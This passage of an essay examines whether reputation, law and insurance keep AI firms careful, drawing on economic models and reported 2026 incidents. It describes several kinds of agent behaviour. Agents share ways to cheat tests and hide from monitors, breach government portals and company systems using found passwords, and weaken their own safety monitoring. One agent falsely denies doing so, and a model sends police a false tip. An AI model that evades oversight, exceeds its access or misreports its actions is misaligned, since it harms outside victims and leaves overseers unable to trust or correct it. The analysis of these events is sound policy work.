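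Hiding a failure is risky, because people may punish a cover-up more harshly than the failure. Browser makers continued to trust Comodo, which reported its false certificates at once, but stopped trusting DigiNotar, which did not. If exposure harms a firm three times as much as a prompt admission, the firm does better on average by hiding the failure whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. That chance is high for an outage that grounds airlines, but much lower for something an AI agent did overnight during a private test.

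In theory, buyers should take a firm's silence about its record as a sign that the record is bad. Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), argued that the best firm in a market will publish its record to stand out. The next best will then publish too, so that buyers don't group it with the worst, and so on until only the worst firm stays silent. But this works only if buyers know that each firm has a record to publish. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if some firms have no information, firms with bad news can hide among them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI company that reports no incidents has had none, has not looked for them or is withholding them.

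Honest reporting can make a careful firm look worse than a careless one. Imagine a careful firm whose agents misbehave ten times in a year. It searches its logs thoroughly, finds nine cases and publishes them all. A careless rival has 50 cases, barely searches, finds five and publishes those. A reader who compares only the published numbers will prefer the careless firm.

### The mechanic who skips the repair

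The fear of looking bad can also change the work itself. In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Ely and Välimäki showed this with a model of a car mechanic whose concern for reputation destroys the whole benefit of trade between the mechanic and customers.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth $100 to the motorist, and the wrong one costs them $200. Nine mechanics in ten are honest and want every customer to get the right repair. The tenth is a crook who replaces every engine. Each motorist visits once and can see which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

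Customers gain $100 from an honest mechanic but lose $50 on average from a crook, who makes the right repair only half the time. Hiring a mechanic is worthwhile if the chance that he is a crook is below about 67%. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a crook replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. If the chance starts at 10%, four replacements in a row raise it to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. A fifth raises it to 78%, and customers stop coming.

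An honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, and the next car also needs a new one. If he replaces it, he loses all his future business. If he does a tune-up instead, he lets that customer down but proves his honesty, because dishonest mechanics never do tune-ups. A mechanic who cares enough about his future business does the tune-up.

Motorists know that a mechanic in this position will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so they avoid anyone who has replaced four engines in a row. A fourth replacement would therefore drive customers away, just as a fifth would have, so a mechanic who has replaced three in a row has the same reason to avoid another, and motorists avoid him too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first customer, so nobody hires any mechanic even though nine in ten are honest.

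The collapse depends on strong assumptions. Ely and Välimäki found that it need not happen if customers also take a long view. A motorist might, for example, hire a mechanic he doubts partly to learn about him. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) identified two key conditions for the collapse, which are that customers can refuse to deal and that anything that would make them want to deal could also look like a sign of a bad type of seller. The result also depends on how much customers remember. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, customers who can see only recent repairs still leave if that record is long enough. If it is short, the mechanic loses his reason to act badly, but only because customers learn too little to change their decisions.

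Business customers of AI firms buy month after month and react little to bad news, so a collapse like the mechanics' is unlikely. But AI firms, like the mechanics, are tempted to avoid some of the most useful things they can do because those things look bad. Searching old logs and inviting outside investigators, for example, both turn up embarrassing cases.

### OpenAI's disclosures

In early September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-used German programming wiki. Independent researchers found that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, sharing ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and to hide from human monitors (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup.

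OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not answer the claim about executives. It said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, but saw the wiki as another example of misalignment (its models pursuing aims nobody had given them). It had already written about misalignment in its research. This plausibly explains how the company classified the two cases, but it leaves out the volunteers who had to clean up the site.

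OpenAI's share of business customers rose in September, so customers' reactions do not explain the silence well. The company may have been more worried about lawmakers. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the July break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer.

On 16 September OpenAI published six safety incidents and a set of rules for reporting more. Any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, will take longer, so people outside the company who are affected by an incident may wait the longest to hear about it.

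By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. All four new cases happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Axios that the company's controls had been too weak to catch such behaviour and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

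OpenAI said its earlier reports had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The new rules are voluntary, as Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose a case. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events and that lawmakers should extend those laws.

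### The Medicare portal

The clearest record of a delay comes from Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team found the breach by going back over billions of test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

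The breach therefore went unreported for 83 days. OpenAI seems not to have known about it for most of the first 54 days, but it knew for the last 29. It sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The government was also slow, as the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese also told Altman he was disappointed, and that three other government systems may have been affected.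 The delay became a second scandal, which a prompt phone call in August would have avoided.

### Anthropic's disclosures

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic started looking through its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in. A week later, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. One model had reached a live database, and another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

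Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, which left the tests connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the research group that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious as the first four.

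| Incident | When it happened | When the firm found it | When the firm disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Over about two months, including June | Weeks before the disclosure, according to unnamed staff | September, after Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email to the agency |
| Claude models in three organisations' systems | Before late July | Between 23 and 30 July | 30 July |
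| Claude model in a fourth system | January | August | 9 September |

Anthropic could probably have hidden the two intrusions that the victims had missed, so the wish to look trustworthy does not always lead firms to hide their failures. But it disclosed them nine days after a rival had admitted something worse, when the comparison helped it. The timing also suggests that one firm's disclosure leads others to check for failures of their own, which benefits the public but does not reward the first firm.

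Some failures become public because someone outside the firm ran the test. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people in nine of its 43 test runs. Anthropic published its own analysis 11 weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic also disclosed in October that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions. Southern also reports that the company cut live web access for its internal tests.

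### Letting outsiders check a safety claim

A company's account of its own safety is a credence good, meaning that most readers cannot judge it even after reading it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR reviewed this part of the report in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted the report's conclusion as their best guess, mainly because they thought the models of July 2026 were not capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples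 that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, this reassurance will stop holding as the models improve, which they do every few months.

The terms of the review limited what METR could find. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could test the company's arguments but not search its records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

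METR got much more access for its next review, but less of the evidence was made public. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as investors trust an auditor's.

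OpenAI set the terms for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and the inquiry left out a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Discussing the inquiry, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR need the laboratories' goodwill to keep their access. AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. METR's record with Anthropic is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR later received more access.

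### A promise that gave way

Firms also try to earn trust by promising in advance what they will do. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Under the new policy it would delay development only if it believed it was leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was significant (Billy Perrigo, "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge," *Time*, 2026).

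Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models, and that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The five invented firms face the same problem, since each gains by skipping tests whatever the others do. Kaplan's argument is serious, because a pause by the most careful firm could leave the field to others. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the firm at a disadvantage, and a close rival creates that disadvantage. OpenAI had already given itself similar leeway in April 2025, when it said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

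Breaking the promise seems to have done Anthropic very little harm. Three days later its dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis, and customers rushed to Claude. So many came because of the dispute that any loss of customers over the policy can't be seen.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular risk reports, including those METR reviewed. It committed less firmly to what it would do but disclosed more of what it knew. The August report lists further changes to the policy, including new thresholds for AI that automates research and for biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds are not necessarily weaker, but Anthropic writes and revises them and decides whether its models have crossed them. METR's doubts in November were about that last decision. Apart from the legal requirements on a company preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic's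 main reason to keep these promises is the embarrassment of breaking them.

### Ways to make failures visible

Restaurants in Los Angeles County show how firms respond when outsiders inspect them and customers can see the results. From January 1998, they had to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to them. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

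The grades may not have caused the fall in illness. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found the same fall in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Jin and Leslie had also noticed a suspicious number of scores at exactly 90, the lowest mark that earned an A, which suggests that some inspectors were lenient.

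The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades affect owners and customers is stronger than the evidence that they prevent illness. Grades also keep careful firms from looking worse because they search harder for their own failures, since inspectors search every kitchen in the same way and owners cannot withhold the results.

Aviation took the opposite approach and kept reports away from the public. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. The FAA normally waives the penalty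 for an accidental breach of its rules if the pilot reports it within ten days.

A similar system could work for AI near misses, such as agents that share notes in a test environment. Laboratories could learn from one another's cases, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's, without honest reports leading to bad headlines. Confidential reporting would not be enough for cases like the Medicare breach, where outsiders need to know so that they can protect themselves. Airlines cannot keep crashes confidential either, and public investigators examine them on terms the airline does not set.

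European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within 15 days, and the worst within two. If a rule like that had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it about two weeks sooner than it did. But the reports go to officials, so customers can't react to them unless the regulator publishes them. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German wiki and would not say when.

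Public scorecards are AI's closest equivalent to restaurant grades. Gray Swan, a security company, tests how often AI agents cheat on tasks and began publishing the results in early December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios, reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

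OpenAI, which had published 19 embarrassing cases, had the model that cheated least by Gray Swan's measure. Most of those cases dated from May or June, so OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem since, but a buyer who had only counted incident reports would not have expected this ranking. Google's two models also had very different results, so a buyer cannot judge a model by its brand.

A scorecard has weaknesses that a kitchen inspection does not. A company can train its models on scenarios like the published ones, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Gray Swan also cannot make anyone display the result, so a chatbot user would have to know that the tracker exists, whereas a diner in Los Angeles sees the grade on the way in.

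## Which harms does reputation fail to prevent, and what can cover them?

Even a widely known failure may cost a firm little if its customers did not suffer. In two studies co-written by Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, American companies that misled their investors lost many times more through damaged reputations than through legal penalties. Companies that polluted lost no significant amount beyond their legal penalties.

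### What misconduct costs a company

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5m per company, but the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out.

For a company valued at $1bn, that would be a fall of $380m. About $93m of it would correct a share price inflated by the false accounts, and about $33m would reflect the legal penalties that investors expected. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining $253m or so to lost reputation, which leads investors to expect that customers will buy less and that lenders and suppliers will ask for tougher terms. On this estimate, lost reputation cost these companies more than 7.5 times as much as legal penalties did.

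The study counts whatever remains after the subtraction as lost reputation, so that figure may include the effect of other bad news, such as signs that the managers are incompetent. The study also covers only companies that the authorities caught. The authorities brought about 40 cases for every 100 companies that corrected their published accounts, which suggests that cheats ran a real risk of getting caught, although honest companies also correct mistakes and some cheats never correct their accounts.

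The result for pollution was very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties, and fell further when the penalties were larger. Investors seem to have expected firms to pay for fines and clean-up but lose little business. According to a summary of the paper by the investment firm Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the researchers measured share prices over the two days around the first press report. They knew the fine in only 148 cases. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the work and got the same result. In more recent cases, share prices fell less and there was still no significant loss of reputation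 on average.

The obvious explanation is that different people suffered. Investors deal with a company repeatedly and can change their terms, but a family living downstream of a paper mill does no business with it and has no terms to change. The mill's customers get the same paper whether or not the mill poisons the river.

But false accounts also prove that a company lied, whereas a spill may have been an accident, so the two studies alone cannot settle the question. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) comes closer because it compares victims within one system of financial regulation. It uses cases from 2001 to early 2011, when British regulators announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the fine, so investors learned everything at once. Companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times their fines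 on average, but share prices did not react when the victims were outsiders, such as people harmed by money laundering.

| Misconduct | Who suffered | Loss of reputation compared with legal penalties |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts, United States, 1978–2002 | Investors | More than 7.5 times as large |
| Pollution, United States, 1980–2000 | Mostly outsiders | No significant loss |
| Financial misconduct, Britain, 2001–2011 | Customers or investors | Large; nearly nine times across all cases |
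| Financial misconduct, Britain, 2001–2011 | Outsiders | No effect on share prices |

### Harm to outsiders

AI agents often harm people who are not customers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. In July 2026, according to Philadelphia police, an Anthropic model sent them a false tip about a murder (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). A false tip can waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person, who may never have used Claude. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one of the four intrusions during Anthropic's own security tests, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

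In such cases, most of the incentive to be careful has to come from the law. The invented AI firm saved $10m a month by skipping its tests, but when the victims were outsiders, the extra 1% chance of a failure cost it only $1.2m in expected lost business. To make testing worthwhile, the law would have to add $8.8m of expected cost. That means damages or fines of $880m if the firm always had to pay, and $2.64bn if it had to pay in only one case out of three.

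Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* gives the general rule that the total penalty a firm expects should equal the harm its conduct does to society. Where reputation adds little to that total, legal penalties have to make up the difference. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should punish harm to outsiders much more heavily than harm to customers. They noted that regulators had begun to do so by fining banks for rigging interest rates and currency markets.

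Legal penalties for pollution were a poor substitute for reputation in one respect, because they seemed erratic. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of why penalties differed between companies. An erratic penalty can still deter a firm if it is high enough on average, but managers will find it easier to ignore than a predictable one.

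### Harm from models used inside the firm

AI firms use their own models before they sell them, and sometimes use models that they never sell. Customers cannot punish failures that happen entirely inside the company, because they don't hear of them. The public knows about two such cases only because OpenAI chose to publish them in October 2026. In both, its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

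Anthropic described the danger in the prospectus it filed that month for its initial public offering. Its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. Anthropic told investors that misaligned models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that flaws could build up from one version of Claude to the next, and that the company might notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress only afterwards (quoted in Carpenter 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*).

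A firm has its own reasons to prevent some of this. A model that corrupts the firm's research wastes its money, even if nobody outside finds out. But the firm counts only its own share of the damage. If a flawed model helps design a successor that millions of people use, most of the harm falls on others, and by then nobody may be able to trace it to the original fault.

### Harm larger than the firm

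In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell worked out what happens when a firm can cause more damage than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a firm judgment proof because a court judgment against it is worth little.

Suppose that spending $10m on care cuts the chance of a $5bn disaster from 2% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm to society by $50m. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, so a firm that can afford to pay the $5bn will spend the $10m. A firm worth $800m can lose only $800m, so the same care saves it an expected $8m, which is less than the care costs. The same is true of any firm worth less than $1bn.

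Shavell showed that a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it was careless, works better for such firms. The $800m firm now escapes liability by taking care, which saves it 2% of $800m, or $16m, so it spends the $10m. Any firm worth more than $500m would do the same. But a negligence rule requires a court to decide how much care was enough, and for AI agents there is little settled practice to compare a firm with. Shavell also found that judgment-proof firms take on too many risky projects, since other people bear part of the risk.

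The largest AI companies can pay for most accidents. Anthropic had $131bn on hand in the autumn of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But its prospectus discusses models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, about 95 times what Anthropic had. Every AI company is judgment proof for disasters on that scale, meaning that it could not pay the damages.

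The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to be careful even without pressure from courts or customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports. Yet Anthropic still builds the technology because its rivals would carry on without it, which is much the same reason it gave for dropping its promise to pause.

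### Why a race makes the future count for less

A good name is worth only as much as the future business it protects, and a firm in a race may doubt that it will have any. In the simplest case, at an interest rate of 5%, a firm that could save $10 by cheating a yearly customer needed a profit of $0.50 a unit to stay honest. If there is also a 30% chance each year that a rival will take all its business, the firm expects far fewer future sales and needs a profit of $5 a unit.

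The pressure is even greater if cutting corners helps a firm beat its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a model if tests show it needs more work, but that the company warned investors this could hurt its competitive position.

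Firms in a race still have some choice. In late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on the industry, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). A firm that expects to win also has large future profits to protect, so racing may make a confident leader more careful and its struggling rivals less careful.

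### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies often describe their own safety however it suits them, but they must be more careful in a prospectus. Under American law, people who buy the shares can sue if the document contains a false statement or omits something important, even if the company made an honest mistake. Anthropic's warnings, like SpaceX's about Grok, therefore show which dangers the company had identified, but not how likely it thought they were.

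Anthropic listed a great many dangers. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, by Mills's count. It includes possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Anthropic conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them, as ABC News reports. Three of the warnings bear directly on whether reputation can keep the company careful:

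- **Insurance.** A catastrophe could be too large for any one insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.
- **Capability and safety.** Anthropic's success depends on having the best models, and their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.
- **Reputation.** The dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide it, and customers may delay purchases or ask for more protection in their contracts.

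Critics object that none of this commits Anthropic to anything. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders and leaves out its risks to everyone else. With the charity Oxfam, he keeps a register of 103 AI risks and the people they harmed, including people in the Netherlands whom a government algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for people who own no shares. Mowshowitz complains that the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

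Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising $81.3bn, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Investors could have believed the warnings and still bought, because a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares. A disaster that costs ten times Anthropic's value is therefore no worse for shareholders than one that costs exactly its value.

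Anthropic's legal form offers outsiders less protection than it may seem to. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

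The critics are right that the warnings are not promises about future conduct, but they may still have legal consequences. A company that has told investors in writing that a harm could happen will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Anthropic knows this and has warned that plaintiffs might use its public statements about AI risk against it. The same fear could lead a less outspoken company to say nothing.

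### Suing after the harm

The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case will test whether the law can punish a failure that business customers barely reacted to. No court has ruled on it yet.

Outsiders have one legal advantage over customers, because they have not signed a contract that could limit their claims. After CrowdStrike's outage, its lawyers argued that a contract limited what a customer could claim. But American courts often refuse to compensate people who lost money without suffering injury or property damage. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local shops could not recover their lost income. An AI agent that disrupts a service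 might cause mostly this kind of loss. A state can often avoid the problem because it can seek penalties for a broken law without proving each victim's loss.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is separately investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It confirmed in October that it had sent both companies subpoenas, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that the FTC was relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and that Anthropic thought the inquiry might force costly changes to its models.

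If the FTC punishes false safety claims, it also makes reputation work better, because customers can then put more faith in what firms tell them. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. The $5bn penalty against Facebook was for breaking an earlier settlement. A firm can also avoid deceiving anyone by making no safety claims at all, so strict enforcement may lead firms to promise less.

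### Insurance

Insurance could solve Shavell's problem if insurers could tell careful firms from careless ones. Full cover for the $5bn disaster would cost a careless firm about $100m and a careful one about $50m, before the insurer's own costs. A firm that had to buy this cover could cut its premium by $50m by spending $10m on care, even if the firm were worth only $800m. A firm of that size would not buy the cover voluntarily, because it would be paying $50m to avoid an expected loss of $8m. In later work Shavell found that compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can see what precautions they take. If insurers can't, every firm pays the same price, and an insured firm has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

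For now, insurers are moving away from AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four ways for the US government to help build a market for AI insurance. Anthropic told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5bn copyright settlement, and the company has promised to cover some customers' legal losses without limit (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

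Insurers have good reasons to hesitate to cover AI. They set prices using past losses, and there are few from AI so far. They also depend on claims arriving separately, as claims for house fires mostly do, but one fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day.

Nuclear power shows one way round this. Under a 1957 law, each American plant must carry about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner has to contribute, which brings the total available to about $16bn. Each utility therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants, and this strengthens the industry's system of mutual inspection. In return, the law caps the utilities' liability, so the public would bear the remaining cost of the worst accidents. A similar scheme for AI would cover medium-sized disasters and leave the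 largest to governments.

### Testing, licensing and the charge of capture

Lawsuits and insurance pay out only after harm has happened, so they don't help when the harm can't be repaired. Outside testers can act earlier, and can also examine models that a company uses only internally. If testing is voluntary, the company decides what the testers see, which is the reason to make testing compulsory.

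In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation to do this. The leading AI companies would have to assess their risks, admit outside testers and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to take in evaluators on its own but thinks the other measures make sense only if they bind the whole industry. In October, Anthropic had given lawmakers its own draft of an AI safety bill (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*).

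A power to block training would amount to a licence, since a company could train a model only as long as the government let it. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. An article in *Lawfare* in October described the result as a licensing system in practice. Under a formal system, the government would at least publish its criteria and let companies appeal.

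David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep competitors out. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable when a company drafts the rules. Anthropic can afford lawyers and safety staff that a newcomer cannot, and it would know better than Congress which thresholds it could meet.

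The details of the plan partly meet his objection. Small firms would be exempt as long as the rules applied only to the leading laboratories, which are all rich enough to comply. The waiting period would also delay the use of AI to improve AI, which Anthropic told investors its business depends on. Anthropic might still gain if the delay held back a rival that was ahead of it. Whether the plan turns into capture will depend mostly on who sets the thresholds and who decides when a company has crossed them. If those people depend on the laboratories for information, money or their next job, the charge of capture will be hard to refute.

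### Reputation's advantage in speed

Defenders of reputation reply that it works faster than law and covers conduct that lawmakers did not foresee. Events in 2026 give them some support. OpenAI changed its contract with the Pentagon within days of a public backlash, and published rules for disclosing incidents less than two weeks after *Reuters* reported that its agents had taken over a German wiki. No American law required either step. California took nearly four months to sue over the Hugging Face break-in, and the case may last years.

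Research on false accounts supports the point about unforeseen conduct. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies lost more reputation when they relied more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten understandings with customers and suppliers that no court would enforce. Armour and colleagues found that the loss did not depend on the size of the fine, which suggests investors judged the conduct for themselves.

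However, speed helps only when the people who react can hurt the firm. The Pentagon deal offended OpenAI's own users, who could leave, but the wiki's volunteers had no such power.

Reputational penalties also depend on somebody uncovering the misconduct. All 585 companies in the study of false accounts had faced action by US authorities. In the British cases, investors generally heard nothing until the regulator announced a fine at the end of its investigation. The share price fell by far more than the fine, but the fall followed an investigation that customers and investors could not have carried out themselves.

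## What can an AI firm do to keep trust or win it back?

Psychologists have tested the most common replies a firm can give after an investigation exposes a failure. An apology works best when people blame the failure on incompetence. When they blame it on dishonesty, a denial works better, and it can work even if it is false.

### Apology and denial

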